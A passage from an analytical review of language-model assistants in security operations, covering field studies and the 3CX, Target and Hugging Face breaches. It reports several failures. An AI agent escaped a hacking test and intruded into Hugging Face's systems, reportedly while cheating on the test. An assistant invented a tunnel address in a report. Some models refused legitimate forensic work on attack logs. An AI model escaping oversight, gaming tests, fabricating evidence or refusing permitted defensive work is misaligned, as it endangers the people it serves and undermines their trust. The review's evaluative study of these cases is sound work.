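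Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking for them. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. The researchers systematically classified the queries but not the answers, so the 4% measures only how often analysts asked for a judgement, and GPT-4 may have influenced many more decisions.

Interviews support the idea that practitioners want to keep these decisions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Overreliance was a central concern.

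Use of the tool at eSentire varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about a sixth of the queries, and 34 used it only lightly. But the number of analysts using it each month rose from four in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, so it was more than a brief novelty for some of them.

Thirteen analysts used the tool for only a month or two. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request, but nine showed no sign of frustration. Two analysts who kept using the tool for months had also run into apparent errors. This only slightly supports the idea, raised by Malamas and Koutras's experiment, that early mistakes permanently discourage people from using a tool.

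### Tools built with a company's analysts

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build tools with some of the company-specific knowledge that a general chatbot lacks. Two doctoral students joined a multinational company's security team remotely for six months and built three tools with its staff. The first tool wrote searches for the SIEM, the second drafted reports on the root causes of incidents, and the third looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the company's security vendor.

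The first version of the search tool annoyed analysts. For each request, it retrieved the most similar example searches from a stored collection for the language model to imitate. All but one of the examples came from the vendor's website. The students had written the other, a search for excessive login failures, from their own experience, and results were worse when the tool did not use it. The tool also had no convenient way to take in the details of an alert, so it filled its searches with generic or invented values.

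The students added a separate box for log data and asked the analysts for examples from their own investigations. Busy analysts were slow to provide any until the SOC's director told them to. The analysts then used the tool more and found it less disruptive. The language model needed local knowledge that existed only in the analysts' habits until someone found time to write it down.

The machine-tracking tool had to query the company's systems by itself to save much work, but the students' original proposal to the company's AI governance team had not covered this. They still had no approval for it when the study ended, and analysts continued to use a slower version that needed manual input.

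Analysts liked the root-cause tool, which had instructions to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing at missing facts. A new recruit used it to begin investigations and thought it could help train others. Another analyst said the tools help "with things I don't know". Analysts may gain most from help with unfamiliar things, but that is also where they are least able to notice a mistake.

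Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and accepted it only if they could inspect it, if it was consistent and if it saved more work than it created. The researchers do not count how often analysts used the tools, found errors or rejected output, so the study can't show how thoroughly the analysts checked the output. The researchers were also judging the adoption of tools they had built.

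### Microsoft's figures from live use

Microsoft has much more data, but the data concern its own products. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had started using the company's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. Among other things, Copilot summarises incidents, explains scripts and turns plain-language requests into log searches.

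The researchers found no significant difference in the first two months. From the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster, relative to the trend among the other organisations. This result only just reached statistical significance, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%.

The difference may also have other causes. The researchers point out that an organisation might buy Copilot because its SOC has a bigger budget, and might hire more analysts at the same time. They also think the organisations with the most to gain are probably the ones that buy it, so others should expect less. The data show when an analyst marked an incident as resolved but not whether the conclusion was right, so closing a real attack quickly because of a misleading summary would count as a time saving.

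In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, customers graded alerts from the detection agent and judged 80.1% of them correct. Tens of thousands of organisations have the agent, but only 208 in the regions Microsoft sampled graded any alerts, and nobody knows whether the ungraded alerts were as accurate. The agent sometimes mistook administrators' work for an attack. It was least accurate on the first stage of an intrusion (73%), when there is little other activity to put a suspicious login in context.

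The customers could also read the agent's description of each attack before grading. If a convincing description led them to accept a false alert, Microsoft would count that alert as correct in its figures.

### An assistant that fills in the ticket

The University of South Florida researchers worked on a much smaller scale but recorded far more about each alert. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as tier-1 analysts in a university's SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that analysts spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part judging whether alerts were real. The researchers therefore built the assistant to collect the evidence and left the judgement to the analysts.

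For a typical alert, the assistant uses outside reputation services to check whether an internet address is known to be malicious. It then searches the SIEM for the internal address that communicated with it. Since networks reassign internal addresses, the assistant next identifies which device held that address at the time, and finally looks up the device's owner. The language model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, much as an analyst would.

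The assistant can only choose from a fixed set of read-only functions, so it can't disable an account, change a system or close a ticket. A bad investigation wastes time but does no direct damage, although an analyst who believes a bad report can still do damage. The model runs on a machine inside the SOC, which keeps names and internal addresses from leaving the university.

At the end, the assistant drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, a recommendation and the supporting evidence. The analyst can inspect every search, ask questions or start again before filing a report under their own name.

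The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers included only analysts who had worked in the SOC for at least six months, to reduce the risk that an analyst would miss a mistake, so the results provide little evidence about beginners.

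### What the analysts kept

Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, agreed with its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. They usually either kept nearly all of the text or rewrote most of the report, and seldom made small corrections. In 20 cases, they kept almost the whole investigation and changed only the recommendation.

The published counts imply the following breakdown.

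| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict | Recommendation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

The 69% figure overstates how persuasive the assistant's recommendations were. For tickets in the first row, the recommendation was to do nothing, so analysts had nothing to remove. They kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets, or about half.

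In 34 of the 36 cases where analysts disagreed with a verdict, they thought the alert less serious than the assistant did. They never overruled a verdict of "benign", which the assistant gave on 38 tickets. Since most alerts are harmless, they may well have been right every time, but they would also have missed any attack that the assistant wrongly called benign.

The assistant labelled seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". Four of these concerned incoming traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The assistant and the analyst had the same facts and differed mainly on whether to call a failed attempt malicious, the ambiguity that Yang and colleagues noted in training data.

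Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. A computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing malware contacts such services too, and the alert linked to a description of one such program as background reading. The assistant looked up that program and reported it as though it were on the computer, although its own search had found no matching activity there.

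### Fifteen tunnels

Fifteen of the 26 alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain and analysts closed as benign came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on someone's computer reachable from the internet. A student might use one to show a friend a project, or an intruder to control a compromised machine. The rule matches the default name of a free tunnel, which is four common words joined by hyphens in front of "trycloudflare.com".

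The assistant could find out which device had contacted the tunnel and what outside services reported about its address. None of its tools showed how common tunnels were on that campus, which is the base rate in the earlier Bayesian account. The analysts knew that students often ran their own devices and that tunnels were ordinary there.

Suppose one in 1,000 tunnels at the university belongs to an intruder, but one in 20 does at a bank, where staff have no reason to create them. With the earlier threshold of 0.2%, an analyst could close an alert at the university but would have to investigate an identical-looking one at the bank.

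Closing 15 such alerts does not show that the analysts had judged the base rate of malicious tunnels correctly. Even if someone had confirmed that all 15 tunnels were harmless, the true share of malicious ones could still have been as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The analysts relied on their wider knowledge of the campus, which the study did not test. At least one of them also saw reason for caution and told the assistant to change a report to recommend blocking the tunnel service.

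A SOC could put this knowledge into the assistant's instructions by telling it to look up the device's owner, treat a tunnel from a student's own device as ordinary, and refer a tunnel from a university server to a person. Telling the assistant only that tunnels are harmless would be risky, because the payroll server has no reason to open one.

Analysts also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty on 26 tickets before closing them as benign. This makes sense if the analyst knew the answer, but unless the report gives the reason, someone reading the ticket after a later intrusion can't tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt or ignored it. Without the reason, the tickets would also be questionable training data.

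### Screenshots and correct text

At first, the assistant reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand, which took away much of the benefit. In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets.

The researchers then had the assistant's software open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. This gave analysts evidence that didn't come from the language model. A model can write "this address has been reported as malicious" even if no service returned that result, but the one in this study handled only text and couldn't produce an image of the service's page. Analysts could therefore verify a result at a glance, which the researchers consider the key to adoption.

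Analysts' use of the assistant rose sharply after the change. They had used it on about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks, compared with 48% in the last four weeks of the researchers' records. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the tickets after the change.

The researchers also report that the typical similarity between the draft and the filed report rose from 50% to 96.7%. A report written from scratch is about 50% similar to the draft because both mention the same addresses and machines. This rise is much weaker evidence because only three tickets predate the screenshots. Analysts filed one of those three drafts almost unchanged, compared with 55% of the later ones. If the rate had been 55% all along, one or none of three drafts would be filed almost unchanged about two times in five.

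The rise in use is harder to attribute to chance, but verifiability may not fully explain it. Analysts in this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports. With a text-only draft, they still had to open each tool to take them, and the new version removed that step. They might have welcomed this even if they had already trusted the text. They also had longer to get used to the assistant, and its developers were working beside them.

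The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by giving analysts a link to each result on some tickets and a screenshot on others. A link lets an analyst check a claim with one click but gives them no picture to paste into the report. If analysts used the links as readily as the screenshots, verifiability would be the better explanation.

The screenshots had two advantages over the chart in the Sandia study. They appeared in the report that analysts had to file anyway, and they showed facts about the event instead of the model's reasoning.

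A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. In the password-stealer case, a screenshot of the page the assistant looked up would have shown a real description of real malware. An analyst who checked only that the page was authentic would have missed that nothing connected the malware to the computer.

### Rewriting the instructions

Analysts could edit the assistant's instructions, save several versions and switch between them. Some analysts like to check every outside address first, while others identify the device first and stop if they find an innocent explanation. They also prefer different layouts for their reports. (The researchers withheld the instructions from publication, as discussed earlier.)

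| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity of draft and filed report |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 38 | 69.8% |
| Researchers' revised version | 15 | 94.2% |
| Analyst's own version | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that the more analysts shaped the assistant, the more comfortable they became with trusting its output. The table shows that their reports resembled its drafts more closely, which does not establish greater trust. The researchers' revision changed only the layout, yet similarity was far higher with it than with the original. An analyst's own version may have scored well for the same reason, because a draft that already follows her preferred layout needs less rewriting. Analysts who wrote instructions were probably also the keenest users.

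Sparing analysts the rewriting is useful in itself. But the assistant's reports could become more similar to the analyst's even if it missed more attacks, so a team that wants to know whether new instructions improve the investigations has to test them on old alerts with known causes.

Analysts' instructions can also introduce mistakes. In one conversation, an analyst told the assistant that everything ending in the university's web domain was harmless. This may have been sensible for the ticket at hand, but an assistant that applied it to every ticket could miss an intruder who had taken over a university server.

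Analysts rarely corrected the assistant in conversation. They sent it further messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, for example to ask whether it had checked another tool or to request the raw data, and they still discarded the draft on four of those tickets. They seem to have found it easier to change the instructions for future tickets, or write the report themselves, than to correct the current draft through further messages.

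### An invented address

On one of the tunnel tickets, the assistant made up a tunnel address and named it as suspicious. The address had the right form, with common words in front of the usual ending, but it did not appear in the alert or in any search result.

The assistant's draft included an invented address that looked no different from a real one. An analyst discovered the mistake by asking the assistant where the address had come from. The assistant's failed searches were easier to notice. For instance, when it gave a reputation service the wrong kind of input, the service rejected the request and the failure appeared in the record.

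Screenshots only partly protect against invented details. They confirm the claims they illustrate, but an analyst reading a report with six screenshots may not notice that a seventh claim has none. Software could do this check better by comparing every address in a draft with the alert and the search results and marking any that appear in neither. It would have caught this invention, but not the password-stealer error, because the malware's details were in the alert.

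The discovery shows only that one analyst was alert on one occasion, though the researchers say it shows that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. Only the researchers' own reading of the transcripts could have revealed any fabrications that analysts missed. Two researchers coded every ticket and found no more, which is reassuring, but they don't say that they traced each claim to its source.

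### Good drafts or too little checking

High reuse of drafts doesn't show whether analysts typically checked them carefully or pasted them in unread, because a sound draft produces the same report either way.

Some of the evidence suggests that analysts did check the assistant's work. They changed a third of the verdicts, and on 12 tickets they supplied facts about a device, user or message that the assistant had failed to find. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports, so on nearly half of the tickets they had looked at something beyond what the assistant showed them.

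Other evidence is less comforting. Most of the changes downgraded alerts, and an analyst can close an alert as harmless without much investigation. Toward the end, one of the three main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may mean the tool was good, but an analyst who always investigates with it gets less practice at noticing what it has missed.

Use of the assistant was voluntary, so the tickets do not represent the SOC's whole queue. Analysts may have given it the kinds of alert they expected it to handle well. In that case, reuse would probably fall if a manager required them to use it on every alert.

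The same problem affects the estimate that the assistant saved 30% to 50% of the time spent on a ticket. Nobody had timed the manual work, so the researchers compared recorded times with what analysts remembered.

| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket, up to an hour for a new kind |
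| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

A3 appears to have saved about half the time. A2 may have saved half the time or almost none, depending on which end of the estimate is right. A5 may have become slower, if most of those tickets were routine. However, the recorded times include any interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. All three analysts said the assistant saved them time, but they were speaking to colleagues who had built it. A SOC could settle the question by deciding at random which tickets get the assistant, as in the controlled experiments described earlier, and timing them all.

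No independent reviewer checked the verdicts either. The researchers suggest hiring analysts to repeat some of the tickets, and the 38 that everyone called benign would be a good place to start. At 15 minutes each, an analyst who had not seen the drafts could reinvestigate them in less than ten hours. Even one missed attack would be important. If the analyst found none, the true error rate could still be up to 7.6%, at 95% confidence, far above the earlier 0.2% threshold, so the SOC would also need to test the assistant on staged attacks.

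## Incidents in which alerts were believed, doubted or ignored

Unlike the South Florida study, investigations of serious breaches usually establish which warnings were correct. In the three breaches below, security software detected signs of a real attack, but people did not act on them at first. The breach at 3CX, a phone-software company, is the only one in which it is clear that people saw the warning and disbelieved it.

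### A trusted program at 3CX

3CX makes software for phone and video calls and says 600,000 companies use it. In March 2023 attackers got malicious code into its desktop app, and 3CX sent the altered app to customers as an ordinary update. Security people call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

SentinelOne's security software watches how programs behave on customers' computers. On 22 March, the company began to see a spike in detections of 3CX's app, according to IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* (2023), a reprint of SentinelOne's account. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other security products were flagging the app. Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that 3CX then did nothing for a week.

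3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied ignoring the alerts. In an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' antivirus engines. The app got the all clear, so 3CX took the alert for a false positive, which he said was not unusual for internet phone apps. 3CX checked again a few days later and got the same result.

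Meanwhile, some customers' software had acted before 3CX issued an alert. *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (Thick, 2023) reports that SentinelOne's product flagged the app on Sunday 26 March at ITS, an Australian company that supplies 3CX phone systems, and in many cases uninstalled it. Even so, the app was able to spread to ITS's clients for about 40 hours between Tuesday afternoon and midday on Thursday 30 March. 3CX's security alert that Thursday, quoted in Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* (2023), said that the problem seemed to come from a library bundled into the app. By then, according to WA SOC's *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (2023), an Australian government advisory, observers had seen the app contact attackers' servers and deliver more malware, and intruders operate machines by hand.

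3CX investigated the alert with an antivirus scan, which was poorly suited to testing it. SentinelOne had flagged what the program did while running, but antivirus scans mostly look for code that resembles known malware. This malware was new, so a clean scan was likely whether or not the alert was right. Suppose 95% of harmless apps and 80% of newly altered ones would pass. A pass would then lower the 9% chance of an attack in the earlier example to just under 8%. Scanning the same app again a few days later with largely the same engines would add very little.

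SentinelOne (2023) found that the attackers' version of the app was digitally signed, which could have misled customers in a similar way. Analysts reasonably treat a signature as a sign of a legitimate program, because it shows that the signer held the company's key. The sudden spike in alerts was also ambiguous, because a detection tool that misjudges a harmless update will start flagging it on many machines at once.

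A list of the outside addresses the app was contacting would have been more useful. 3CX knew better than anyone which servers its program should contact, so its engineers might have spotted the attackers' servers quickly. Customers were the ones receiving the alerts, but most could not have done this. 3CX could also have compared each bundled library with the copy its original developers published.

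The security company CrowdStrike had stronger evidence. The structure of the app's traffic and an encryption key matched those in an attack from 7 March, which CrowdStrike had attributed with high confidence to a group linked to North Korea. A harmless phone app would almost never use the same encryption key as an attacker. Galea said that 3CX understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it the full details. SentinelOne could hardly have put this evidence in its alerts on 22 March, since a week later it still saw no obvious connection to any known group.

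3CX could have recommended the browser version of its app as a precaution on 22 March, while it looked into the alerts. Sonic Internet + Voice's *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (2023) records that it eventually told customers to uninstall the desktop app and use the browser version instead. If the alerts had turned out to be false, many customers would have switched for nothing and 3CX would have been embarrassed, but most of the harm from ignoring a true alert would fall on customers. A supplier that considers only the harm to itself will therefore dismiss such alerts too readily.

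### Unanswered alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, describes several warnings that Target's security team seems not to have acted on.

Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November the attackers installed three variants of a program for moving stolen data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. FireEye's malware detection system reportedly raised urgent alerts at each installation, on the same server the antivirus software had flagged. Data began leaving on 2 December. Target's finance chief testified that the company learned of the breach only when the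 Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, twelve days after the first FireEye alert. Target removed most of the malware on 15 December.

The FireEye alert gave the malware only a generic name, "malware.binary". The committee's staff thought Target's team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. They were guessing, because they had no account from the people who received the alerts. Their guess combines two explanations: the team distrusted the alerts, and it received too many of them. A third possibility is that nobody was clearly responsible for acting. Target's records could help distinguish between these explanations.

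| Explanation | What the alert records would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Analysts opened the alerts, considered them and closed them as false | Evidence in the alert that analysts can check |
| Overload | The alerts stayed unopened, or analysts closed them in seconds along with many others | Fewer alerts, or a better ranking |
| Unclear responsibility | An analyst passed the alerts on and nobody took the next step | A named person who has to respond |

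The staff report contains no such records. It relies on press reports and outside analyses, and says that the full story might have to wait for Target's forensic examination.

Target's team had also not allowed FireEye's software to delete malware automatically. This does not necessarily show distrust, because 30 November fell on the weekend after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest shopping weekends of the year. A retailer might reasonably refuse to let even very accurate software delete files from its servers at such a time, but it then needs someone to read the alerts promptly.

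Target's tools reportedly held better evidence than the name "malware.binary" conveyed. FireEye's software had identified the outside servers to which the malware would send data, and a second product had flagged the same machine two days earlier. An alert combining these facts would have been harder to dismiss and easier to pick out of a long queue. It would have made no difference if the team had already believed the alerts and each person thought someone else was handling them.

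### An alert that paged nobody at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a test of its hacking ability spent about two and a half days in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was running on OpenAI's models. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A language model sorts the signals from the company's security tools, and the connections among those signals revealed the break-in.

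Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* followed on 27 July 2026. According to *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security company Anzenna, Hugging Face acknowledged in this report that its software had assembled "a coherent attack signal" but had not raised the alert's priority or paged anyone on call. This delayed the responders. Anzenna points out that Hugging Face did not say when the software made the connection, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

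Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone doubted the alert. A clearer explanation of the model's reasoning would not have helped a responder who didn't know the alert existed. The intruder had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious signals to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This will work only if false alarms are rare enough that responders keep answering the pages.

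Once involved, the responders closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives some outside support for their account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The responders also had to find out what the intruder had done. They recovered about 17,600 of its actions, some of which took place elsewhere before it reached Hugging Face. At one minute per action, one person would need about 37 eight-hour shifts to read them all. Hugging Face had AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but its disclosure gives no count of the agents' mistakes.

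Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the first models the responders tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety rules did not distinguish between investigating an attack and carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A SOC that plans to use an assistant in an emergency can check for such refusals beforehand by giving it the logs of an old attack.

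The team also had reason to doubt its first results. An automated scan of the logs found few stolen secrets because the intruder had compressed and scrambled much of its data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the team used GLM-5.2 to undo the scrambling and then recovered about four times as many secrets. If the team had treated the first scan as complete and replaced only the credentials it found, it could have left many others usable.

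One of the most important questions was whether the intruder had tampered with software that other people download. The team could answer it without trusting a language model, by comparing the published packages with their expected digests, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A reviewer can repeat that comparison in moments, but checking an AI-written timeline of 17,600 actions means going back to the logs.

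### Hindsight and missing cases

Few incident reports cover correct dismissals, so they can badly mislead readers about how often dismissals are wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies each dismiss an alert about a trusted program, and 998 of them are right. The other two suffer breaches and publish reports. Somebody who reads only those reports will see only mistaken dismissals, although 99.8% of the companies were right. If 3CX's app had been harmless, the forum thread would probably have ended after a few replies, and few people outside the company would have heard of Galea's VirusTotal check.

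Hindsight also makes the right alert look easier to find than it was. The Senate staff knew which server the attackers had used when they reviewed each stage of the attack for chances to stop it. Target's analysts had to identify a possible attack from a queue of alerts. The staff report doesn't say how many other alerts they had. If there were 500 equally vague ones that week, investigating them all at 20 minutes each would have taken 167 hours. Even afterwards, experts disagreed about how sophisticated the malware was. A US Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated", while a director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting".

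The people who write these accounts often have something at stake. Galea had reason to emphasise that 3CX had checked its app, and SentinelOne that its product had caught the problem. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a downloadable model ready, and it hosts such models. Early accounts can also be incomplete. Readers learned on 16 July that AI had detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, but they didn't learn until eleven days later that the alert had not paged anyone.

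These cases therefore show how a correct warning goes unheeded, but not how often that happens or whether analysts would do better overall if they believed more of their alerts. To learn that, a SOC would need to review random closed alerts, as described earlier, as thoroughly as it would investigate a breach.
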